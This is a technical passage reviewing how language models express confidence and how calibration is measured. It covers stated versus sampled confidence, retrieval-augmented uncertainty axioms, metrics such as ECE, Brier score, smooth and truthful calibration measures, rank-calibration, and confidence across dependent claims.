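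*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite ranking for two newer models. It compares three measures on 99 trivia questions: the confidence each model stated with its answer, the probability it gave in a separate call that the answer was correct, and how well three further samples agreed with the original answer. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

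| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability written afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Part of the gap comes from using only three samples, which allow just four possible scores, so many right and wrong answers tie. Matta and colleagues used 16 samples and a model that stated near certainty almost every time, and they found that sampling performed much better than stated confidence. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the models made only nine and eight errors, too few to rank the measures very precisely.

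All three extra samples repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine cases and two of Sonnet's eight. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to shared misconceptions. Chance could explain some of it. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, three samples will all match that answer about a third of the time.

The same experiment shows how much the results depend on the answer key. Automatic matching marked several right answers as wrong, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". Correcting these and dropping one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. A right answer that the key marks as wrong looks like an overconfident error. Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the key accepted are still counted as right.

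*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that token entropy is useless for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, because it was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets. Semantic entropy from five samples did vary, and sending uncertain questions to a larger model raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

These two findings are hard to reconcile. In one example, a model answers "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples give D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal sampled with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which always selects a token whose probability is above 0.999, so the five samples would have been identical if the reported token probabilities were right. Either the two measurements come from different settings or one of them is faulty.

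The gains in accuracy are also weak evidence about the score, because a better model answers more questions correctly whichever ones it receives. The smallest model gained an average of 26 points with Phi-3.5-mini as the helper, but only 3 with a larger model from its own family. None of Mudgal's seven approaches sends questions at random, a comparison that would have shown how much the entropy contributes. The individual figures are also imprecise, because each combination had only 20 to 50 questions.

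Translation is harder for measures of spread because a sentence can have many good translations. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used translations from English into five languages. People had marked the errors in these translations. For Aya23 and Llama3-70B, the paper compared the probability and entropy of each token with five ways of asking the model how sure it was about each word or token.

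Every method did poorly at finding wrong tokens. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, while random guessing scored about 0.05. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Asking the model for a phrase such as "fairly certain" for each word was the best method for Llama and the worst for Aya. Stated and internal confidence had little or no correlation, so combining them might find more errors than using either alone.

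Entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had the lowest calibration error, at 0.06 for Aya and 0.05 for Llama. But the random baseline implies that only about 4 to 6% of tokens were wrong, so assigning every token 95% confidence would give an even lower error, about 0.03, without identifying any mistakes.

### Stated confidence

A stated confidence can in principle reflect whether an answer is true, regardless of its wording, because the model can judge the claim as a whole. But many models use only a few values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, small models that had only been pre-trained mostly chose 8 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. A system can't use such scores to rank its answers, because most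 of the scores are tied.

Saturation does the most harm on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small assistants on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options and the models were right 16 to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. On easier tests, neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better calibrated. Training as an assistant seems to contribute to the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the stated confidence of assistants had an average calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the models they were built from.

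A model's internal activations often contain the information needed for a better confidence score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites simple classifiers trained on these activations. They separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. For free text, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy from five samples. The two measures usually matched more closely in assistants than in the models those assistants were built from, and more closely on trivia than on questions about a conversation.

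The wording of the request also affects the stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked their two models about the same answers again in equivalent words, the stated probability changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and found larger models more stable. Zhang and colleagues report that approval or criticism in the prompt can also raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. An operator who sets a threshold must therefore keep the wording used to test it.

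### What training on accuracy teaches

Developers can train a model to predict its own accuracy. The scoring rules described earlier reward accurate predictions, but they don't determine which information the model uses to make them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) investigated this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on medicine, general science and arithmetic. The researchers attached a small read-out to each model's last layer and trained the model with it to predict the probability that it would give to the correct option. The model predicted this before answering, without reasoning in steps.

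On topics excluded from training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73. For the percentages the models wrote before training, it was 0.04. Part of that difference may come from replacing a written number with a read-out.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with consistency, which they define as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy over the options to its maximum. Consistency is high whenever a model keeps choosing the same option, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Trained confidence was high for many questions on which the model reliably picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

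The proposed explanation is distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered different specialities from those in training. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to consistency on questions less similar to the training set (a correlation of 0.49). When confidence was read from the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

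The models seem to have learned a general way to estimate how concentrated their own answers are, and also which familiar kinds of question they get wrong. Only the general method carries over to new subjects. On an unfamiliar subject, a trained confidence may therefore give roughly the same information as sampling, with less computation, and would miss the same confident errors. The experiment covers small models that answer from memory, so it does not show whether a model that reasons at length could detect more of its errors.

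Internal confidence, whatever it tracks, seems to affect what models do. The Austrian newspaper Heute describes experiments at Google DeepMind on GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and other models. The models first answered multiple-choice questions and then had the option to abstain. They abstained more often when their internal confidence was low, as if they applied a threshold. The researchers then changed activity related to confidence inside the models. The models abstained less often when this activity was strengthened and more often when it was suppressed, which is evidence that the link is causal.

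The press account probably refers to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which has the same phased design. Its prompt for stated confidence offers ten phrases with fixed ranges, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), so the meaning of each phrase is clear. But the threshold for abstaining remains implicit, and it may not suit either the student or the nurse from the earlier example, who need different thresholds.

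### When the system adds documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms for how uncertainty should then change. They assume that the documents are true and don't contradict themselves.

1. If the model keeps its answer and the document supports it, uncertainty falls.
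2. If the model keeps its answer and the document contradicts it, uncertainty rises.
3. If the model switches from an answer the document contradicts to one it supports, the new answer is less uncertain than the old one.
4. If the model switches from a supported answer to a contradicted one, the new answer is more uncertain.
5. If the model keeps its answer and the document is irrelevant, uncertainty stays about the same.

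For example, a model might answer that Manchester United play at Wembley Stadium. If it still answers Wembley after being given a document that lists Old Trafford as their stadium, the second axiom requires its uncertainty to be higher than it was without the document.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven scores with Llama 2 and Mistral models, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and ten samples per question. The table shows how often four of the scores met the first four axioms when Llama 2 answered factual questions from the PopQA dataset using documents found by a standard search method. Eccentricity, another similarity score, measures how far the answers lie from their centre.

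| Score | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over strings | 66% | 42% | 88% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 72% | 32% | 94% | 29% |
| Eigenvalue score | 55% | 7% | 93% | 21% |
| Eccentricity | 52% | 7% | 87% | 18% |

The scores behave much like one that falls whenever the prompt includes a document. Such a score would pass axioms 1 and 3 and fail axioms 2 and 4. Even irrelevant documents lowered average uncertainty on PopQA, cutting the degree score for Mistral from 0.48 to 0.05. With Llama 2, no score met axiom 5 on all three datasets.

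The tendency to fall is a defect, but the failure rates overstate it. Soudani and colleagues derive axioms 3 and 4 from the premise that every false answer should be more uncertain than every true one. Calibrated probabilities cannot satisfy that premise, because some answers with a 90% chance of being right are wrong and some with a 60% chance are right. The main test of axiom 2 also counts every unchanged wrong answer as a contradiction, without checking that the document is relevant to it. When documents were chosen for their relevance, the semantic entropy of such answers still fell from 4.39 to 4.11, but the change was not statistically significant.

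Axiom 2 also concerns confidence in a particular answer, while all seven scores describe the spread of answers to the question. A document can make the answers less varied while making the reported answer less credible. For example, a model might answer Wembley 50% of the time and five other grounds 10% each, then answer Wembley and Old Trafford 50% each after reading the document. The entropy falls from 2.16 bits to 1 bit, although the document supports a specific rival to Wembley.

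To fix this, Soudani and colleagues multiply each score by a factor that depends on whether the answer changed and whether the document supports it. When they used a fact-checking model to judge support, the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA rose from 0.638 to 0.725. They present this as evidence for the axioms, but the share of cases that met axiom 2 stayed at 32%. The fact-checker adds information about the answer that the spread of samples doesn't contain, and that is enough to explain the improvement.

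## How calibration is defined and measured

A user who sees "80%" beside an answer expects about 80 of every 100 such answers to be right. A system is calibrated if this holds for every value it reports. Written with c for the reported confidence, the condition is

P(the answer is right, given a report of c) = c.

The probability on the left depends on the questions as well as the system, so a system can be calibrated on trivia but not on medicine. Testers estimate this probability by grouping answers with the same reported confidence and calculating the fraction that are right.

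### One test through every metric

Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It reports 0.9 for 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 0.6 for the other 100, of which 60 are right. The reports of 0.6 match the outcomes, and the reports of 0.9 are too high by 0.1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05.

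The root-mean-square form squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives √(0.5 × 0.1²) = 0.071. It penalises one large gap more than several small ones. If both groups had a gap of 0.05, both forms would give 0.05.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between each report and its own outcome. It is 0.17 in the 0.9 group, 0.24 in the 0.6 group and 0.205 over the whole test.

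The Brier score is so much larger than the ECE because it also counts uncertainty that honest reports can't avoid. In 1973 the American meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms. In a group with confidence c and accuracy a, the average penalty is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaged over all groups, a(1 − a) equals ā(1 − ā) minus the variance of a between groups, where ā is the overall accuracy. Therefore

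Brier score = average of (c − a)² − average of (a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

= 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205.

The calibration term, 0.005, is the amount that gaps between reported confidence and actual accuracy add to the score. Resolution, 0.010, measures how well the reports separate answers that are more often right from those that are less often right, and it lowers the score. The base-rate term, 0.210, depends only on the overall accuracy of 70%.

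A system that reported 0.7 for all 200 answers would have a calibration error of zero, because 140 of the 200 are right. It would also have no resolution, so its Brier score would be 0.21. The table compares this system's reports with the original reports and with reports that match each group's accuracy.

| Reports | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Log score (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
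| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.878 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.881 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.846 | 0.62 |

Whether the original reports are better than the constant depends on the user. A user who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one accepts answers above 0.75. This user accepts the 0.9 group and gains 80 − 3 × 20 = 20, whereas with the constant report they would accept nothing and gain nothing. A user who loses about 5.7 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one has a threshold of 0.85. This user also accepts the 0.9 group but loses about 33, so the constant would have been better for them.

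Reported confidence can also have good resolution without depending on the answer it accompanies. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A score equal to the chance of success on the question has an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. But the score is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

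### Errors that depend on the bins

Most systems report many different values, such as 0.87 and 0.883, so testers sort the reports into bins, often ten intervals of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose that 70 of the answers at 0.6 had been right instead of 60. The system would be underconfident by 0.1 in that group and overconfident by 0.1 in the other, with an ECE of 0.10. A tester who used only two bins, below and above 0.5, would put all 200 answers in the upper bin, where confidence and accuracy both average 0.75, and get an ECE of 0. Changing the bins can also change which system ranks as best calibrated. This was found in 2021 and prompted the work in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025).

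Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but each contains fewer answers, so chance has a larger effect. If answers at 0.9 have a 90% chance of being right, a bin of 20 will still show an average gap of about 0.05, because ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors. Even on the full test of 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated system that reported 0.9 and 0.6 would have an average ECE of about 0.03. An ECE from a small test means little unless the tester also gives the ECE that chance alone would produce.

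Tiny changes in the reports can also make ECE jump. If a different amount, less than 0.001, is added to each report from the system that reports 0.7 for everything, then without bins every answer forms its own group. Each group has a gap of about 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.42. Bins prevent this jump only when the reports are not close to a bin's edge. Near an edge, as Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, a tiny change can split a calibrated group across two bins and produce a large error.

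### Smooth error and distance from calibration

Let c be the reported confidence, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. ECE is the largest possible average of w(c)·(c − y), where the tester may choose any weight w(c) between −1 and 1 for each reported value. The average is largest when the weight is 1 where the system is overconfident and −1 where it is underconfident. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines smooth calibration error in the same way, but with the restriction that the weights for two reports can differ by no more than the reports do, so nearly identical reports must have nearly identical weights. For the system with slightly altered reports of 0.7, smooth error stays below 0.002.

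On the original test, a weight of 1 everywhere gives the maximum, so smooth error is 0.05, the same as ECE. If 70 of the answers at 0.6 were right, smooth error would be 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, while ECE would be 0.10.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a reference point for judging which figure is closer to the truth: the smallest average change to the reports that would make the system calibrated. On the original test this distance is 0.05. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 calibrates the system with an average change of that size. No smaller change can work, because the reports average 0.75 and calibrated reports must average 0.70, the overall accuracy.

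When the two groups have opposite errors, changing the reports to 0.8 and 0.7 moves them by an average of 0.10. A smaller correction may be possible. Swapping the reports of ten wrong answers at 0.9 and ten right answers at 0.6 would make 90 of the 100 answers at 0.9 right, and 60 of the 100 at 0.6. This changes 20 reports by 0.3 each, an average of 0.03 over the whole test. But a system could make the swap only if something about the questions identified those 20 answers, and a tester who sees only reports and outcomes can't tell whether the questions contain that information.

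The distance could therefore be as high as 0.10 or no more than 0.03, depending on what the questions reveal. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls the largest and smallest possible values the upper and lower distance, and shows that the upper is at most four times the square root of the lower. Smooth error is always within a constant factor of the lower distance. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), smooth error is essentially the best estimate that can be made from reports and outcomes.

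That is a good reason to prefer smooth error for comparing systems, and *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* excludes ECE and ordinary binned error from the measures that reliably track distance from calibration. It is a weaker reason to show smooth error to users, because an answer marked 0.9 in this example has an 80% chance of being right, and a user couldn't infer that gap from a smooth error of 0.015.

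### Scores that misreporting can improve

Many calibration measures can give a better score to a forecaster who reports less than they know. In an example from Hartline, Hu and Wu's *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every event has its own probability between one third and two thirds, and a forecaster knows and reports all of them. Because each report is unique, expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by comparing it with a single outcome, and the gap is at least one third. A forecaster who reports 0.5 every time has an ECE close to zero on a large test. Training a model only to minimise ECE could therefore push it towards a constant report. Smooth error and distance from calibration have a milder form of the same weakness, since replacing all the reports with their average never raises either of them.

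Proper scoring rules reward honest reports, but they don't measure calibration alone. In the running example, a system that honestly reported 0.8 and 0.6 would have a Brier score of about 0.20 however long the test lasted, even though it is calibrated. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced the goal of a calibration measure that also rewards honest reports. It calls a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. A measure that is always zero meets this definition, so a useful measure must also approach zero for calibrated systems as the test grows and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones.

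Hartline and colleagues found a measure, averaged two-bin error, that meets all these conditions when the system makes its reports before seeing any outcomes.

1. Choose a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and sort the reports into those below it and the rest.
2. In each bin, add up c − y over all the answers and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of answers.
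4. Average the result over all cut-offs.

In the original test, c − y adds up to 90 − 80 = 10 in the 0.9 group and to 0 in the 0.6 group. Every cut-off gives 10²/200² = 0.0025.

The usual squared binned error can favor reports that fill fewer bins, because it divides each squared total by the size of its bin as well as by the size of the test. Suppose the true chances in the two groups are 0.8 and 0.6. With the usual formula, chance alone adds an average of 0.002 for the honest reports, which fill two bins, but only 0.001 for a constant report of 0.7, which fills one, so the constant report has the lower expected error. With the two-bin error, chance adds 0.001 in both cases, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the tester sorts them. The expected error is then 0.001 for honest reports and 0.0035 for reports of 0.9 and 0.6.

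The constant report scores 0.001, the same as the honest report. It scores worse only when the mix of easy and hard questions is itself random, and then only slightly, at 0.00105. A truthful calibration measure therefore removes the advantage of hiding information but gives almost no incentive to reveal it. Testers still need the Brier score or another proper score to provide that incentive.

Exact truthfulness is impossible if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next report. Suppose the first 100 events are fair coin tosses, the next 100 certainly won't happen, and the last 100 certainly will. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, then 0, then 1. If 56 of the tosses come up heads, the honest forecaster's ECE is 0.02. But a forecaster who also reports 0.5 for 12 of the events that certainly won't happen has 56 successes in 112 reports of 0.5, and an ECE of 0.

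Gokul and colleagues prove that every measure that can separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters is open to some manipulation of this kind, even when the events are independent. In the simplest version of their argument, a forecaster reports 0.5 for a series of fair tosses and, by rare chance, every one comes up tails. Next comes an equally long series of tosses that are certain to come up heads. Continuing to report 0.5 makes the whole record look perfectly calibrated, while honestly switching to 1 leaves a long list of 0.5 forecasts for tosses that all came up tails.

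The practical damage is small because such runs are very rare. The same paper shows how to build measures for which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially with the length of the test. These measures start from smooth error, subtract an allowance for sampling noise and add the Brier score with a small weight. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) identifies a different limit. A measure meant to protect every user could take the worst result over all proper scoring rules, but it would not reward honesty, even though each of those rules does.

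### Turning an entropy into a probability

Entropy can't be calibrated as it stands because it isn't a probability. Question A's entropy, for example, is 1.77 bits. Rescaling entropy to between 0 and 1 still doesn't make it calibrated. One minus the ratio of entropy to its maximum is 0.24 for A and 0 for B, but A's leading answer is right 60% of the time and B's is right 50% of the time.

One remedy is to fit a recalibration map on answers marked right or wrong. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + b))), which turns a score s into a probability p. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never reverses the order of the scores. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin. In the running example, all three can turn 0.9 into 0.8 and leave 0.6 unchanged, which removes the calibration term of the Brier score. Only histogram binning can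 change the order of the scores, so the other two can't fix a score that ranks answers badly.

Converting entropy to confidence loses information. The earlier distribution with a leading answer at 0.83 has the same entropy as B, 1 bit, although B's leading probability is only 0.5. If both kinds of question are equally common, the conversion gives each a confidence of about 0.67. This is calibrated on average, but its Brier score is 0.223, worse than the 0.196 from reporting 0.83 and 0.5. If confidence can't rise with entropy, the conversion also can't rank A above B, although A is right more often. The best it can do is give both 0.55.

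### Calibrating only the ranks

Rank-calibration, from Huang and colleagues, avoids the conversion by asking only whether higher uncertainty goes with lower average correctness. An answer whose uncertainty is among the lowest 10% should have an expected correctness among the highest 10%. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two ranks:

RCE = average over U of |P(r(U′) ≥ r(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)|,

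where r(u) is the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u, and U′ is the uncertainty of another randomly chosen answer.

On a test made up equally of questions like A and B, entropy has an RCE of 0.5 because it puts the two in the wrong order, while the probability of the leading answer has an RCE of 0. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Huang and colleagues prove that a strictly decreasing map can turn an uncertainty measure into a calibrated confidence exactly when its RCE is zero. Computing the RCE therefore shows whether such a map exists before anyone tries to fit one.

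RCE also works with graded correctness, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference text. Other metrics need a cut-off between right and wrong, and the choice of cut-off can change which measure does best. With GPT-3.5 on trivia, the negative log probability of the response had a worse AUROC than the other measures when the cut-off was below 0.2 and the best when it was above 0.8. RCE still depends on how the tester scores correctness. For a Llama 2 assistant on reading questions, the degree score from the previous section had an RCE of 0.07 with one similarity measure and 0.29 with another.

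Rank-calibration ignores whether the reported confidence matches the actual accuracy. A system that reports 0.9 and 0.6 has an RCE of 0 whether the two groups are right 80% and 60% of the time or 30% and 20%, so nobody can use its RCE to set a threshold for accepting its answers. A system that always reports the same confidence also has an RCE of 0, because all its ranks tie. Among scores that take many values, pure noise and a score that ranks every answer backwards both have an RCE of 0.5, although reversing the sign of the backward score would make its ranking perfect.

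### Comparing entropy with log loss

Entropy has a natural counterpart in the log loss, the average surprise at the actual outcomes. If each question in the running example has two possible answers, a report of 0.9 implies an entropy of 0.47 bits. The log loss in that group is 0.79 bits, so the average surprise is greater than the reports imply. For the 0.6 group, both are 0.97 bits.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, apply this comparison to long text. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average surprisal (negative log probability) it assigns to its own text equals the average it assigns to human text. They gave models with up to 72 billion parameters the opening of a Wikipedia article, a story or a computer program, and measured both quantities over up to 1,024 tokens. Models that had only been pre-trained had too much entropy, and the excess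 grew as the text got longer, while the surprisal of human text did not rise.

The suggested cause is that a model sometimes generates a rare token, which becomes part of its own input, so it must then continue from unfamiliar text. Larger models are trained on more text, but that text always contains new rare tokens. For articles and stories, the error shrank only as about the 0.05th to 0.1th power of model size. Even with a power of 0.1, cutting the error to a tenth would take a model ten billion times larger. For programs, where rare tokens make up less of the text, the power was about 0.3.

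Lowering a model's temperature or training it to follow instructions reduces its entropy but raises its log loss on human text. The largest instruction-trained models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could correct the entropy without raising the log loss, though it would be impractical to run.

This comparison doesn't require answers to be marked right or wrong, but it applies only to averages over a whole collection of text. Excess entropy in one place can cancel a shortage elsewhere, and the constant report also passes, with 0.88 bits on both sides. Because the comparison is with human writing, a model that matched the frequency of human errors would pass as well. The comparison can show that a model's distribution is too wide or too narrow overall, but it can't help a user decide whether to accept a particular answer.

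### Calibration at the level of meanings

For short answers, testers can check calibration by using the share of samples with the most common meaning as the confidence. Using this method and a smoothed version of ECE, Nakkiran and colleagues found that models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated. Calibration did not clearly depend on model size, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

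They also propose an explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on 60% of them. Reducing the probability of every string that expresses its leading answer, until the total was 60%, would lower its log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Pre-training minimises log loss, so it should already have made any such improvement that is easy to learn. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial support, that pre-training finds all the easy adjustments.

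To make the adjustment, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France but implausible for a problem that takes ten steps of reasoning, so the theory doesn't predict calibration on such problems. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-ons predicted well, the models tended to be well calibrated.

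These results are compatible with the excess entropy that Cao and colleagues found, because few errors can accumulate in a one-line answer. The two studies' findings agree for long outputs, since pre-trained models that reason step by step also spread their final answers too widely.

### What later training changes

The explanation covers only training that minimises log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was pre-trained, the second was trained to imitate example dialogues, which also minimises log loss, and the third had further training on which of two responses people preferred. The third was less well calibrated than the other two. Preference training rewards the favoured response, so it can concentrate probability on one answer regardless of how often that answer is right. This result comes from a single family of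 models, but it fits the wider pattern of overconfident assistants. There are exceptions to that pattern, as the review by Abbasli and colleagues found underconfidence as well as overconfidence in recent models.

Calibration on one subject may not carry over to another. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant to state its uncertainty on trivia and search-engine questions, then tested it on grade-school mathematics. One version learned from a Brier reward, and the other to reproduce an entropy that Platt scaling had converted into a probability.

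| Version | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 34.2% | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Scaled entropy | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.67 |

On mathematics, the two trained versions ranked answers equally well, but the Brier-trained model's error was ten times the other's. Its confidence was at the wrong level overall, so recalibrating it on some marked mathematics answers would probably remove much of the gap. The study covers one model and one new subject. Earlier results with a Brier reward showed improvement on unfamiliar questions, so the reward doesn't always fail in this way.

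Confidence reports that look perfectly calibrated on the original test can be miscalibrated when the subject shifts. Suppose the system in the running example now reports 0.8 for each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. Fifty are history answers, of which 48 are right, and 50 are medical answers, of which 32 are right. If a hospital asks only the medical questions, 64% of the answers will be right, although the system reports 80% confidence.

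*Calibration Is Not Enough* compared ten ways of estimating confidence across 11 models. Most gave nearly the same confidence when the prompt or answer was reworded without changing its meaning, but most also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. Their stability may come partly from estimates that depend on the question and very little on the answer, as in the simulation where every answer to a question received the same score.

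### Confidence that identifies the model

In an extreme case, stated confidence depends on which model gives it and hardly at all on whether the answer is correct. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. The table gives accuracy and average stated confidence when the prompt didn't mention the source of the texts. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the prompt.

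| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.015 |

Like the constant report of 0.7, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated on average but had no detectable relation to whether a particular match was right. Each model's confidence also stayed within a fairly narrow range. DeepSeek V4's reports had a standard deviation of only 5 points, while the six models' averages differed by up to 26 points. Lee concludes that stated confidence is a far better predictor of which model produced it than of whether the answer is correct.

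The study uses only three texts on one topic, which Lee chose because they run against stereotype. A model that relies on the stereotype will be most confident where the stereotype gives the wrong answer, so negative correlations are less surprising here than on ordinary questions. On the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues described earlier, the stated confidence of two recent models separated right from wrong answers very well.

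The differences between models matter for any service that applies one confidence threshold to several of them. On this task, a threshold of 75% would accept most of DeepSeek V4's matches and reject most of Claude Fable 5's, although DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time. An operator would have to recalibrate each model separately. If a model's confidence is unrelated to correctness, the best recalibration assigns the same confidence to every answer.

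## Confidence in outputs that depend on one another

A system can be perfectly calibrated on single answers and still mislead a user who relies on several of them together. Two outputs depend on one another if learning whether one is right changes the probability that the other is right. This is usually true of the claims in a biography, the steps of an agent's task and the votes of several models. Confidence in the combined result then depends on how often errors occur together.

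### Several claims in one answer

Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

Without independence, two simple arguments limit the probability. All ten claims can be true only if the first one is, so the probability can't exceed 0.95. For the lower limit, add up the ten chances of error, which gives 0.5. This sum counts a biography with several errors more than once, so the chance of at least one error is no higher than 0.5, and all ten claims are true with a probability of at least 0.5. For claims with probabilities p_i,

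max(0, 1 − Σ_i (1 − p_i)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min_i p_i.

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The separate probabilities alone can't narrow the range, because both ends are possible. If the errors always occur together, 95% of biographies have no errors. If no biography has more than one error, 50% have none.

Errors in real text often share a cause. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a person. In 90% of cases it describes the right person and every claim is true. In the other 10% it confuses two people with the same name, and each claim independently has a 50% chance of being true. Each claim has a 95% chance of being true overall, but the probability that all ten are true is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.90.

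If a shared cause like this is the only source of dependence and affects all the claims equally, the product of their individual probabilities is a lower bound on the probability that all of them are true. If θ is the chance that a claim is true once the cause is known, the probability that all ten are true is the average of θ¹⁰, which is never below the tenth power of the average θ. A designer with evidence that errors come from shared causes could therefore report "at least 60%".

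A system that has no information about the dependence should report the range, 50% to 95%. The range is sometimes enough for a decision. The nurse from the earlier example, who accepts only answers above 0.95, should reject the biography as a whole, and a user with a threshold of 0.4 should accept it. The student's threshold of 0.55 lies inside the range, so the system can't advise the student without more information. The system can also report the expected number of false claims, which is 0.5 whatever the dependence, because it is the sum of each claim's probability of being false. That figure is useful to an editor who plans to check every claim.

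As the number of claims grows, the range of possible probabilities that all of them are true soon becomes too wide to help. For twenty claims at 0.95 each, it runs from 0 to 0.95, and guaranteeing at least a 90% chance that ten claims are all true would require 99% confidence in each. For long answers, developers therefore need data on how the claims depend on one another. They can grade whole answers, counting an answer as right only if every claim in it is true, and use those grades to recalibrate the confidence in whole answers.

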